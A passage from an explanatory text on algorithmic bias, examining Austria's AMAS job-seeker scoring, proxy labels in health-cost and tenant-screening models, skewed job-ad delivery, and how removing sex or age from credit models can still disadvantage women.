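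The banding may have directed many women toward support. Among newly registered people with complete records, Holl and colleagues put 39% of men's cases and 21% of women's in the high band, and 3% and 5% in the low band. The remaining 58% of men's cases and 74% of women's were in the middle band, which was to receive most of the support. These figures exclude people with patchy employment records, such as parents returning to work, whom AMS assessed with separate models. Among Viennese job seekers with such records, 29% of cases were in the low band.

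Older people's position is even less certain because Holl and colleagues did not publish coefficients for the long-term model, which decided who fell into the low band. The −0.70 coefficient for people aged 50 or over shows that AMAS kept many of them out of the high band, but not how many ended up in the low band and lost access to the most expensive training.

### Describing the market and dividing the help

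One defence of AMAS is that its coefficients only reflected the labour market, where employers hired fewer women and older people. The accuracy figures offer some support for this. In the high band, 80% of both men and women found work, and in the low band, 85% of men and 84% of women did not, so people in the same band had nearly the same chance of finding work, whether they were men or women. AMS also said that it already used the same characteristics to define target groups for its support programmes.

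Critics replied that AMS used the description to decide how to allocate help. If employers' prejudice pushed a 55-year-old's long-term chance below 25%, she could lose the training that might have overcome it. A summary of the critics' main study, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS-Algorithm*, argues that the score, though intended as an extra aid for advisers, had far-reaching consequences for job seekers. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) records both positions, that the lower scores would in theory direct more support to disadvantaged people and that in practice the system could have harmed the support they got.

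Both sides have a point, because a deduction brings someone more help if it moves them from the high band to the middle one, but less if it moves them from the middle band to the low one. AMS gave the middle band the most help because it costs relatively little to bring people with moderate prospects up to an acceptable level, and much more to do the same for people with poor prospects. But that is a choice about how to spend public money, and the model's accuracy cannot justify it.

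Another objection applied regardless of who gained. A woman with no children and no plans for any still received the deduction for being a woman, because other women had found work less often. A forecast that uses sex can be wrong about her even if it is right on average.

Achterhold and colleagues tested the model's fairness on outside data, the only such test they knew of. They rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients and applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014, holding back 30% for evaluation. AMS did not use the low band for this age group, so the model only sorted people into the high and middle bands. It misclassified about a third of people, and only half of those it put in the high band found work.

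The model's errors ran in the opposite direction from the one the adult coefficients suggest. Women in the evaluation group found work at a rate 9 percentage points higher than men, but the model placed them in the high band at a rate 19 points higher. Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in the high band was also 19 points higher for women. These women needed help and would have been less likely to get it because the model was too optimistic about them. The sample was small, at about 200 people, and advisers had already given some job seekers support that may have changed their outcomes. Still, the result shows that the sign of a coefficient is not enough to identify which group a model will disadvantage.

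### The court case

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021. It argued that no law gave AMS sufficient authority to profile people in this way, and that the score amounted to an automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, ruling that existing law covered the processing and that advisers made the final decision.

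The European Court of Justice changed the legal test in December 2023, when it ruled in a German case about credit scores that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score to make its decision. Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, applied this reasoning to AMAS. It agreed that the law let AMS process the data to assess job prospects. But it annulled the 2020 judgment and sent the case back because the lower court had not established how strongly the score influenced the choice of band.

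The lower court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers interviewed every job seeker before assessing them and could correct the score, and that the software could not undo their corrections, as PPC Land reports. AMS training slides (2020) had also called the score a "second opinion", but they listed exceptions to the advisers' power to decide, including cases where a further check contradicted the adviser's assessment. The court ruled out another ordinary appeal but left the authority the option of an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

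Eurofound also says that the ruling supports the continued use of AMAS, but the ban had already forced AMS to delete its work in the autumn of 2020, destroying almost all of a development worth about €2.5 million. The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that AMS would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The dispute was always about data protection, so it did not settle whether deducting points for sex or age was unlawful discrimination.

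### Accurate records of unfair outcomes

In the hiring example, the label is wrong as a measure of ability because twenty women who could do the job were given the same 0 as people who could not. The Austrian label was accurate because it recorded whether a person had worked for 90 days. If employers turn away applicants over 50, those applicants wait longer for work, and a forecast that ignored this would overestimate their chances of finding it.

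The hiring employer could replace the wrong labels with better ones by asking assessors to grade samples of applicants' work without seeing their names, then training a model on the grades. Women would benefit, and so would the employer, because it would stop overlooking capable people.

The same approach would backfire at an employment service. If an analyst adjusted the Austrian records so that older people appeared to find work as quickly as younger ones, more older people would be placed in the high band and lose help they need. Achterhold and colleagues similarly argue that giving women and men equal shares of support would not take sufficient account of real differences in their chances of finding work.

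When the record is accurate, it makes more sense to change what the institution does with the score. An employment service could give the most help to the people with the lowest chances of finding work, or to those whose chances the help would raise most. Training might raise a 55-year-old's chance of work from 20% to 40% and a 25-year-old's from 60% to 65%. The older person gains four times as much, but the service can't tell this from the forecasts of 20% and 60%, so it would need evidence on the effects of training. Neither policy does anything about employers who turn older applicants away, which is a matter for anti-discrimination law.

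The same label can be accurate for one purpose and biased for another. "Found work within seven months" is a reasonable measure of who needed help. But an employer who used it to measure who is a good worker would repeat the mistake in the hiring example, because it reflects both people's ability and any prejudice among employers who turned them down.

### Decisions that become the next training data

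When the employer retrains its model, the records will include the model's own decisions. Suppose it filled 50 places with the model that uses first names, and so hired 50 men and no women. Managers had hired 30 of 50 capable women in the first round, and the model selected none of 50 in the second. A new model trained on both rounds gives a capable woman a score of 0.3, down from 0.6, while a capable man stays at 1. This would happen even if the prejudiced managers had left the company before the second round.

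In this feedback loop, each rejection enters the data as a completed label, so it looks like new evidence that women are unsuitable. This makes the loop worse in one respect than the problem with refused loans, which leave a visible gap in the data. Fraud investigations can create a similar loop, since officials find fraud only among the people they investigate.

Feedback can also reduce a gap. If an employment service directs effective training to people with low scores, more of them find work, and the next model will rate similar people higher. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) simulates this situation, using invented data and a design inspired by the Austrian system. Each simulated job seeker has two skills and belongs to one of two groups, which differ on average in the second skill. Employers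 know both skills, but the employment service knows only the first and learns from past cases how long similar people took to find a job.

Scher and colleagues compared a simulated employment service that uses group membership in its forecasts with one that does not. Including group membership makes the forecasts more accurate, but two people with identical skills can then get different help. They concluded that judging the long-term effects requires careful modelling of the surrounding labour market, including whether employers are biased. The study gives reason not to assume that every feedback loop makes things worse, but a simulation cannot show what happens in a real employment office.

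Glickman and Sharot measured part of a feedback loop between people and AI in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Volunteers looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy overall. They chose "more sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New volunteers who saw the network's answers went from choosing "more sad" about 50% of the time to about 56%.

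The jump from 53% to 65% resembles what happened when the hiring employer had only 50 places. When cases are hard to tell apart, a model can make fewer errors by leaning towards the more common answer, which turns a slight tendency in the labels into a strong one in the decisions. If used as training labels, the new volunteers' answers would have been more biased than those of people who had never seen the network.

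The experiment followed only one cycle of the loop, and judging faces for a few minutes is very different from hiring. Measuring a loop inside a working institution is harder, because the job market and the applicants change at the same time as the model. Neither Amazon's tool nor AMAS can provide such a measurement, because Amazon disbanded its team and AMS never took AMAS beyond a pilot.

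## What the system is told to predict or maximise

Amazon's models marked down the word "women's", and the Austrian formula subtracted points for being a woman. A system can also favour some groups when its goal mentions no group and its records are accurate. Predicting next year's medical costs, delivering an advert cheaply and making as few errors as possible are neutral-sounding goals that can each leave some people worse served than others.

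### Medical costs in place of medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so they use software to rank patients. Ideally the software would rank them by need, but no database records need. Insurance claims record what each patient's care cost, and sicker patients usually cost more, so developers commonly train the software to predict future costs. Cost is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of something that isn't recorded.

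Using cost to measure need fails when equally sick people do not get equal care. Suppose each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending for patients with good access to doctors and $700 for patients with poor access. If the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000, a patient with good access qualifies with 8 units of need, while a patient with poor access must have 11.4. Patients with poor access must be 43% sicker to qualify wherever the cutoff is set, even if every cost prediction is correct.

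In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

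The product's scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but they were not well calibrated for illness. At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26%. Among patients in the top 5%, actual costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

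A count of recorded illnesses is an imperfect measure, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But the researchers also compared clinical measurements and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. The gap is therefore not just due to how doctors record diagnoses.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kinds of input, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

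| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding expensive and sick patients, but the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first and the last. An operator that compared only overall accuracy could easily have concluded that the choice of label did not matter.

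The product's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With the same inputs and training process, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, at the same enrolment rates, the share would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

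The usual checks on a label can miss this fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test because it is well measured and reliable. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes comparing candidate labels on a small sample before anyone builds the full model. It compared costs with chronic conditions in 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

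Adding inputs can also make a proxy label more harmful. In the worked example, a model with data on who has good access will predict $1,000 or $700 per unit of need, depending on access. Without that input, and if the two groups are equally large, it will predict about $850 for everyone and admit people from both groups at a need of 9.4. Leaving out the access data therefore makes the cost predictions worse but improves the ranking by need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines when leaving out an input helps in this way and revisits the health-cost case.

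### What the health-cost study implies for poor patients

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients by race, but the mechanism they found, unequal access to care, should also affect poor patients. Everyone in their sample had insurance, yet the paper lists other barriers to care that come with poverty, such as distance, lack of transport and the demands of jobs and childcare. Its main text gives no results by income, so the size of any gap for poor patients is unknown.

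*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. This is a different problem from that of the cost model, which was accurate but predicted the wrong outcome. A cost label probably also underrates poor patients' needs, but the cited studies do not measure by how much.

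### A tenant's debts in place of the rent

A landlord mainly wants to know whether the rent will arrive. If the applicant has a housing voucher, a public agency pays much of the rent directly to the landlord. The law firm Cohen Milstein, which represented tenants in a case against the screening company SafeRent, says the agency pays over 73% on average. For a flat that costs $1,500 a month, the tenant would then pay about $405. An applicant's missed credit card payments are a poor guide to whether the agency will pay the other $1,095.

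The case, Louis v. SafeRent, began in Massachusetts in 2022. According to NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's scores disadvantaged applicants by race and by source of income. They said Black and Hispanic voucher holders disproportionately got low scores and lost homes because of them. Cohen Milstein says the formula ignored the value of vouchers and landlords could not adjust the score to include it. The plaintiffs also objected to the weight the formula gave to credit information.

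SafeRent replied that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the decisions. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the plaintiffs and the US Justice Department argued the company could still be liable because its score played a role in access to housing. In July 2023 the judge let most of the case go ahead. The hospital study gives some reason to doubt SafeRent's defence in practice, since doctors who were free to depart from a score mostly selected patients much as the score did.

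The court approved a $2.275 million settlement in November 2024. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers one class of tenants defined by income and another defined by race. For five years, landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). SafeRent admitted no fault and said its scores were lawful.

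Because the parties settled, no trial established how often voucher holders with low scores failed to pay their rent, the figure that would show how badly the score served landlords. Credit history may still be of some use in assessing voucher holders, since a landlord depends on the tenant for the rent the voucher doesn't cover and for the condition of the flat. But a score that treats a tenant who owes $405 as if she owed $1,500 predicts the wrong outcome.

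A more recent dispute concerns the use of computer activity as a proxy for good work. Mion (2026), in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*, reports that 26 employees accused Meta of using AI and keystroke monitoring to choose whom to lay off. They say this penalised people on medical or parental leave. An employee who was away for four months of the year and worked normally for the other eight would show a third less activity than an equally productive colleague who took no leave. If a company did not adjust for this, its scores would most penalise the people who took the most leave, who in the case of parental leave are usually women. These are allegations. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that in July 2026 a judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

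### Adverts that go where attention is cheap

When a Facebook user's page has room for an advert, the platform holds an instant auction among advertisers. Other advertisers' bids can therefore determine who sees a job advert, even if the employer wants to reach everyone.

Suppose an employer bids up to 20 cents to show its advert to any adult. Shops bid more for women than for men, so they outbid the employer on 60 of 100 chances to reach a woman but only 40 of 100 chances to reach a man. The advert reaches 60 men and 40 women, although the employer bid the same for both.

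For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) advertised information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics on Facebook in 191 countries, and asked the platform to show the advert to men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45%.

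Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations for the gap. Women clicked on 0.167% of showings and men on 0.131%, so women were not ignoring the advert. Women were also more active than men on Facebook, so a shortage of female users did not seem to be the cause. If the platform had learned local prejudices about women's work, the gap should have been larger in countries with less gender equality, but the researchers found no such relationship.

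The remaining explanation was that adverts cost more to show to women. Facebook's suggested bids were higher for women than for men, especially at the ages where the gap in showings was largest. Data from an online retailer suggested a reason, as women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to buy something. The careers website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, but this is consistent with women being more expensive to reach, because the website had set the same maximum bid for everyone and lost the more expensive auctions.

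A later study, *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market* by Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas, found that this price difference is widespread but varies between countries. It used Facebook price estimates for 187 countries and 40 territories. Women cost more to reach in 79% of the audiences examined, and in 98% of those in highly developed countries. Some less developed countries in the Middle East and Africa showed no premium. The typical premium is unclear because the paper gives the median as 30% in its abstract but 14% in its list of findings.

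In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, users aged 65 or over received under 8% of the showings, although they clicked at least as readily as people in most younger groups. This is weaker evidence of a disadvantage than the figures for women, because Facebook may have fewer users in that age group.

An obvious way to correct the imbalance is to run separate campaigns for men and women, with a higher bid for women. When the researchers tried this, the platform rejected the advert because US anti-discrimination law does not allow employers to aim job adverts at only one sex.

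### Adverts that go to whoever might click

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019) tested the price explanation more directly by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at high ones. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach proportionally fewer women without knowing it.

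They also found an effect that does not depend on price. Facebook's auction uses an estimate of how likely a user is to respond, so an advert can win with a lower bid if the platform rates it as relevant to that user. To isolate this effect, the researchers ran adverts for 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget, target audience and objective of maximising clicks. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain this difference, because all the adverts faced the same competition.

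To test whether the platform was only responding to users' interests, the researchers used pictures that were 98% transparent. These looked like blank white squares to people but still contained image data that a computer could read. When the target audience was all US adults, adverts with hidden pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for those chosen to appeal to women. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook had evidently classified the images automatically and predicted who would like them.

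Some of these predictions may be right, since more men than women may well click on adverts for lumber jobs. But a woman who wants such a job cannot click on the advert if she is never shown it. The experiment used the researchers' own adverts, so it cannot show how skewed job adverts on Facebook are in general.

Equality bodies in two European countries have since ruled on this kind of advert delivery. A lawyer for one of the claimants told Anadolu Ajansı that the campaign group Global Witness had bought Facebook adverts for real vacancies, using neutral wording and images. Facebook showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. The group reported similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the UK and South Africa.

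On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the Institute's view that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The Institute also held that Meta had failed to show that its system did not discriminate, according to a CNN story on broadcaster KVIA's website. The burden of proof matters because only the platform can see the whole delivery process.

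France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their sex and that this amounted to indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The women's groups Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures had brought the case with Global Witness (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

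Meta already had a system for adjusting advert delivery in the United States, which it built to settle a Justice Department lawsuit over housing adverts. The system compares the people who see an advert with those eligible to see it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if too many men are seeing the advert, the system changes its bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes it as covering age, sex and race in adverts for housing, jobs and credit, but only on Meta's own platforms.

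*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) sets out how the settlement measures success. For sex, the measure is

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|).

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60% of the showings go to men, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points. The settlement requires 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings to have a variance below that, so an advert with 59% of its showings going to men passes. The formula uses only shares, so the platform could meet the target by showing an advert to fewer men without showing it to any more women. The evaluation found that Meta's system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached.

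### Errors averaged over everyone

Because training minimises the average penalty over everyone, it can favour the largest group even if nobody has chosen a bad proxy label.

Suppose group A makes up 90% of a service's users and group B the other 10%. The developer can choose between two models.

| | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Average error rate | Errors per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
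| Model 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 45 in A and 30 in B |
| Model 2 | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 72 in A and 10 in B |

Ordinary training selects Model 1 because its average error is lower, although it fails members of group B six times as often as members of group A. For every 1,000 users, Model 2 would make 20 fewer errors in group B and 27 more in group A. If group A made up less than about 87% of users, Model 2 would have the lower average error, so the choice of model depends on the mix of users as well as on how well each model works.

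A large group's errors can also get little weight if its members spend little. If the two groups are the same size but A's members spend nine times as much, a company that weights errors by revenue gives A 90% of the weight and again chooses Model 1. This could matter more than group size for poor users, who are numerous but bring in less money per person.

The example assumes that the developer has to choose between the groups. A more flexible model might have error rates of 5% in A and 10% in B, and then averaging would do no harm. In Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data, weighting the income groups equally left the accuracy gap almost unchanged, because the poorer group's records contained less information. Averaging is a problem when one formula has to fit groups with different patterns, or when a developer stops improving a model once the average looks good.

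Developers can instead use training methods that protect the worst-served group. The issue also arises in post-training, where a developer may tune a chatbot to please raters on average.

### Real goals and convenient substitutes

An operator can reply that it is entitled to pursue low costs or high profits. How well this answers the criticism depends on whether the objective is what the operator really wants. One test is whether the operator would keep the objective if it could record what it cared about at no extra cost.

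By that test, total cost looks like a substitute in the hospital programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable case for using cost, since the programme partly aims to save money and the highest-cost patients might benefit most. Cost was also the industry's usual standard. But such programmes do not reduce overall spending. They mainly prevent medical crises, while spending on other things, such as primary care and help at home, rises.

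A manager who cared only about money should therefore try to predict avoidable costs. The patients identified by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the model trained on total costs. It was also fairer, raising the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. However, an insurer that only wanted to know how much to set aside for next year's bills would be right to predict total costs.

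SafeRent's case is similar if the plaintiffs described the formula correctly. A landlord who wants the rent paid has no reason to ignore a voucher through which a public agency pays most of it. Including the voucher would help poor applicants and give the landlord a better forecast.

Job adverts are harder to judge because the parties involved have different goals. Facebook wants revenue, and selling women's attention to the highest bidder serves that goal well. An employer wants suitable applicants, and cheap clicks are a proxy for them. The careers website in Lambrecht and Tucker's test wanted to reach both sexes, but it reached fewer women than men because other companies were competing to advertise to women.

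Competition will not necessarily solve this. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who discriminate lose money because their rivals can hire the people they reject for less. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that advertisers face the opposite incentive, because the group that misses out costs more to reach. An advertiser that insists on reaching women and men equally pays more than a rival that does not.

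If the objective is only a substitute for the operator's real goal, the operator can often replace it and get a better and fairer system. If the objective is the real goal, narrowing the gap usually costs somebody money, as it did for Meta's advertisers. A private company can at least say that its purpose is profit, but a public employment service or benefits office cannot rely on that defence in the same way, because its purpose includes serving people who are expensive to help.

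## Why deleting sex, age and income does not remove them

Many lenders and employers delete sex and age from their data before training a model, and some leave out income too. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes this policy, "fairness through unawareness", as how financial institutions have historically tried to comply with anti-discrimination law. It prevents a formula from openly subtracting points for being a woman, as the Austrian one did. But the remaining inputs usually carry information about the deleted trait, and in some cases women do worse under a model that ignores sex than under one that uses it.

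### Clues in the other columns

A first name often reveals an applicant's sex, and a career gap hints at it because more women than men stop work to look after children. A graduation year indicates age almost as well as a date of birth, and someone with 30 years of work history must be at least in their mid-forties. A postcode indicates income wherever rich and poor people live apart, and an applicant's phone can indicate it too. Accessible Law, a publication based at the University of North Texas at Dallas, gives phone type, email provider and shopping hours as examples of inputs a credit model might include.

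Weak clues to a trait become strong evidence when combined. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and three unrelated characteristics are each twice as common among women as among men. An applicant with one of them has a 67% chance of being a woman. For an applicant with all three, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, or 89%. Online lenders may have hundreds of inputs, so they can often identify a trait that no single input reveals. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* found that the other inputs in a Taiwanese credit dataset still contained signals of sex after sex itself was removed.

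### What the model learns instead

Suppose an outcome y depends on an input x and a trait s:

y = βx + γs

The trait is in turn related to the input by s = δx + error, where the error is unrelated to x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (β + γδ)x + γ × error.

A model without access to s treats the last term as noise and learns the coefficient β + γδ for x. Here β is the input's own effect, and γδ is the part of the trait's effect that the model attributes to x. Statisticians call this second part omitted-variable bias.

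For example, an employer trains a model on managers' ratings of 200 employees. The usual rating is 70. Managers take off 2 points for a career break (β = −2) and, out of prejudice, 10 points for being a woman (γ = −10). Half of the employees have had a career break. Women make up 70% of those with a break and 30% of those without, so the difference, δ, is 0.4. Without sex as an input, the model's coefficient for a career break is −2 + (−10 × 0.4), or −6. The model therefore takes off six points for a break, four of them because employees who have had one are more likely to be women.

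| Predicted rating | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Man, no career break | 70 | 67 |
| Man, career break | 68 | 61 |
| Woman, no career break | 60 | 67 |
| Woman, career break | 58 | 61 |
| Average gap between men and women | 10.8 | 2.4 |

Deleting sex shrinks the gap here by more than three quarters, but the remaining gap is still three times the 0.8 points that career breaks alone would cause. Men with a career break lose 7 points because their records resemble women's. If the employer added enough other inputs to identify every applicant's sex, the gap would return to 10.8 points.

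### More flexible models for mortgages

This suggests that powerful models could be dangerous because they combine clues better. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tested the idea on US mortgages, using data that linked borrowers' race and ethnicity to their repayment records. They predicted default with logistic regression, the traditional method, and with more flexible machine learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between groups and within them.

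A flexible model could have this effect by inferring borrowers' race from the other inputs, which the researchers call triangulation, or by finding real patterns that a simpler formula misses. For instance, heavy debts might raise the risk of default mainly for borrowers who also made a small down payment. A model that captures this pattern will raise its risk estimates for everyone with both characteristics. If Black borrowers are more likely to have both, their estimates will rise more often, even if race has no connection with default once the model accounts for debts and down payments.

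To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues also added race as an input to the models. If the flexible model's advantage came mainly from reconstructing race, a traditional model that included race should do almost as well. But adding race improved the traditional model's accuracy much less than switching to machine learning did. The researchers attribute most of the change in interest rates to flexibility.

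So a lender could not have prevented most of the widening by finding and removing proxies. This result concerns race and ethnicity in one market. Triangulation could matter more for sex or age, because inputs such as names and dates reveal them more directly.

### When a model needs to know who is a woman

In the employer's example, γ was negative, so hiding sex helped women. In consumer credit, γ often seems to be positive. *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions* (Lee and Yang, 2024) notes that women tend to have less access to loans despite evidence that they repay better. A lender that hides sex from its model then also hides information that favours women.

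Suppose that among people with three years of work experience, 88% of women and 78% of men repay. If the imaginary lender can consider sex, it applies its 86% cutoff and approves the women but refuses the men. If it can't, it has to give everyone in this group the same estimate. The data has one woman for every four men, so that estimate is 80%, and the lender refuses them all. It loses the women's business, and they miss out on loans that most of them would have repaid.

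In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues simulated this problem with data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They compared three sets of rules. The first, like Singapore's, lets a lender collect applicants' gender and use it in its model. The second, like the European Union's, lets the lender collect gender but not use it as an input for individual decisions. The third, based on US rules for non-mortgage loans, forbids both.

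Banning the use of gender made discrimination about 2.8 times as large and cut profits by about 0.25%, according to *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers. Discrimination was measured by comparing the shares of approved women and approved men who repay. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one of the simulations, allowing lenders to use gender reduced women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. A lender that had rejected 10 of every 100 women would then reject five to seven.

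The algebra above explains the harm to women in the logistic regressions. In the machine learning models, removing gender also changed which other inputs the training process created and kept. Some inputs are useful only in combination with gender, so the process drops them once gender is removed. The machine learning models still discriminated less than logistic regression did. In Fuster and colleagues' data, by contrast, more flexible models widened the gaps between racial groups.

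Kelley and colleagues also tried guessing each applicant's gender from the other inputs and giving the model the guess. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, but if 80% of borrowers are men, guessing "man" every time is right 80% of the time. More tellingly, using the guesses removed almost 70% of the discrimination. This means the inputs contained much of the missing information about gender, but a model trained only to predict default had not made full use of it.

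These results come from simulations on people who had already received loans, and earlier lending decisions may have created part of women's better repayment record. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025), 720 Egyptian loan officers reviewed past small-business loan applications under randomly assigned names. Officers approved the same application 6.2% more often if it had a man's name, and the gap was concentrated among poor-quality loans, such as those that later defaulted. If officers approve weak male applicants and refuse equally weak women, the women who get loans will repay more often than the men, even if male and female applicants are equally reliable. A model that scored women higher because of this record would be right about past borrowers but might be too optimistic about new female applicants.

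Jung's experiment also shows that hiding applicants' names should work well when a loan officer favours men, because it removes the cause of the unequal treatment. A statistical model uses sex as evidence, so the effect on women of hiding it depends on whether that evidence counted for or against them.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. One of Apple's co-founders said he had also received far better terms than his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it did not know applicants' gender or marital status. Within days it raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

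The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, in which women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact. It also had the bank explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department, and in every case the bank could point to lawful factors such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments.

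The regulator attributed the spouses' different limits to their credit histories, which can differ even when a couple shares money. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one had several cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. Someone who pays bills as an authorised user of a spouse's card also builds a weaker record than the account holder. Apple Card made these differences more visible because it did not allow authorised users, so each spouse had to apply separately.

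The regulator did criticise the companies because customer service staff could not explain the credit limits and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. The bank dropped the six-month rule after the complaints. The regulator also warned in its report that lawful inputs such as income and credit history can reflect past discrimination against women.

The investigation cleared the bank of holding women to openly different standards, but left open whether its model judged their risk correctly. A model that never receives an applicant's sex will treat two people with identical inputs identically, so a comparison of women and men with equivalent files is bound to look reassuring. It cannot detect a case like the one with three years' experience, in which women repay more often than men with the same file. To detect that, the regulator would have needed to compare how men and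 women repaid after the bank had assessed them as equally risky. The report includes no such comparison, and the card was only a few months old when the complaints began.

### Recent evidence on women's scores and interest rates

Two studies published in 2025 make the missing comparison for other lenders. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) summarises work by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang on subprime borrowers in the United States. Women's credit scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's after the researchers accounted for payment history, debts and length of credit history. Women with the same score as men defaulted equally often or less often, which suggests that the scores overstated women's risk rather than reflecting some other difference in their files.

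*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 three-year loans from an American online lending platform in 2019. The data were unusually complete and included every input to the platform's risk model. The platform set interest rates automatically without using sex, so the researchers estimated each borrower's sex from their first name.

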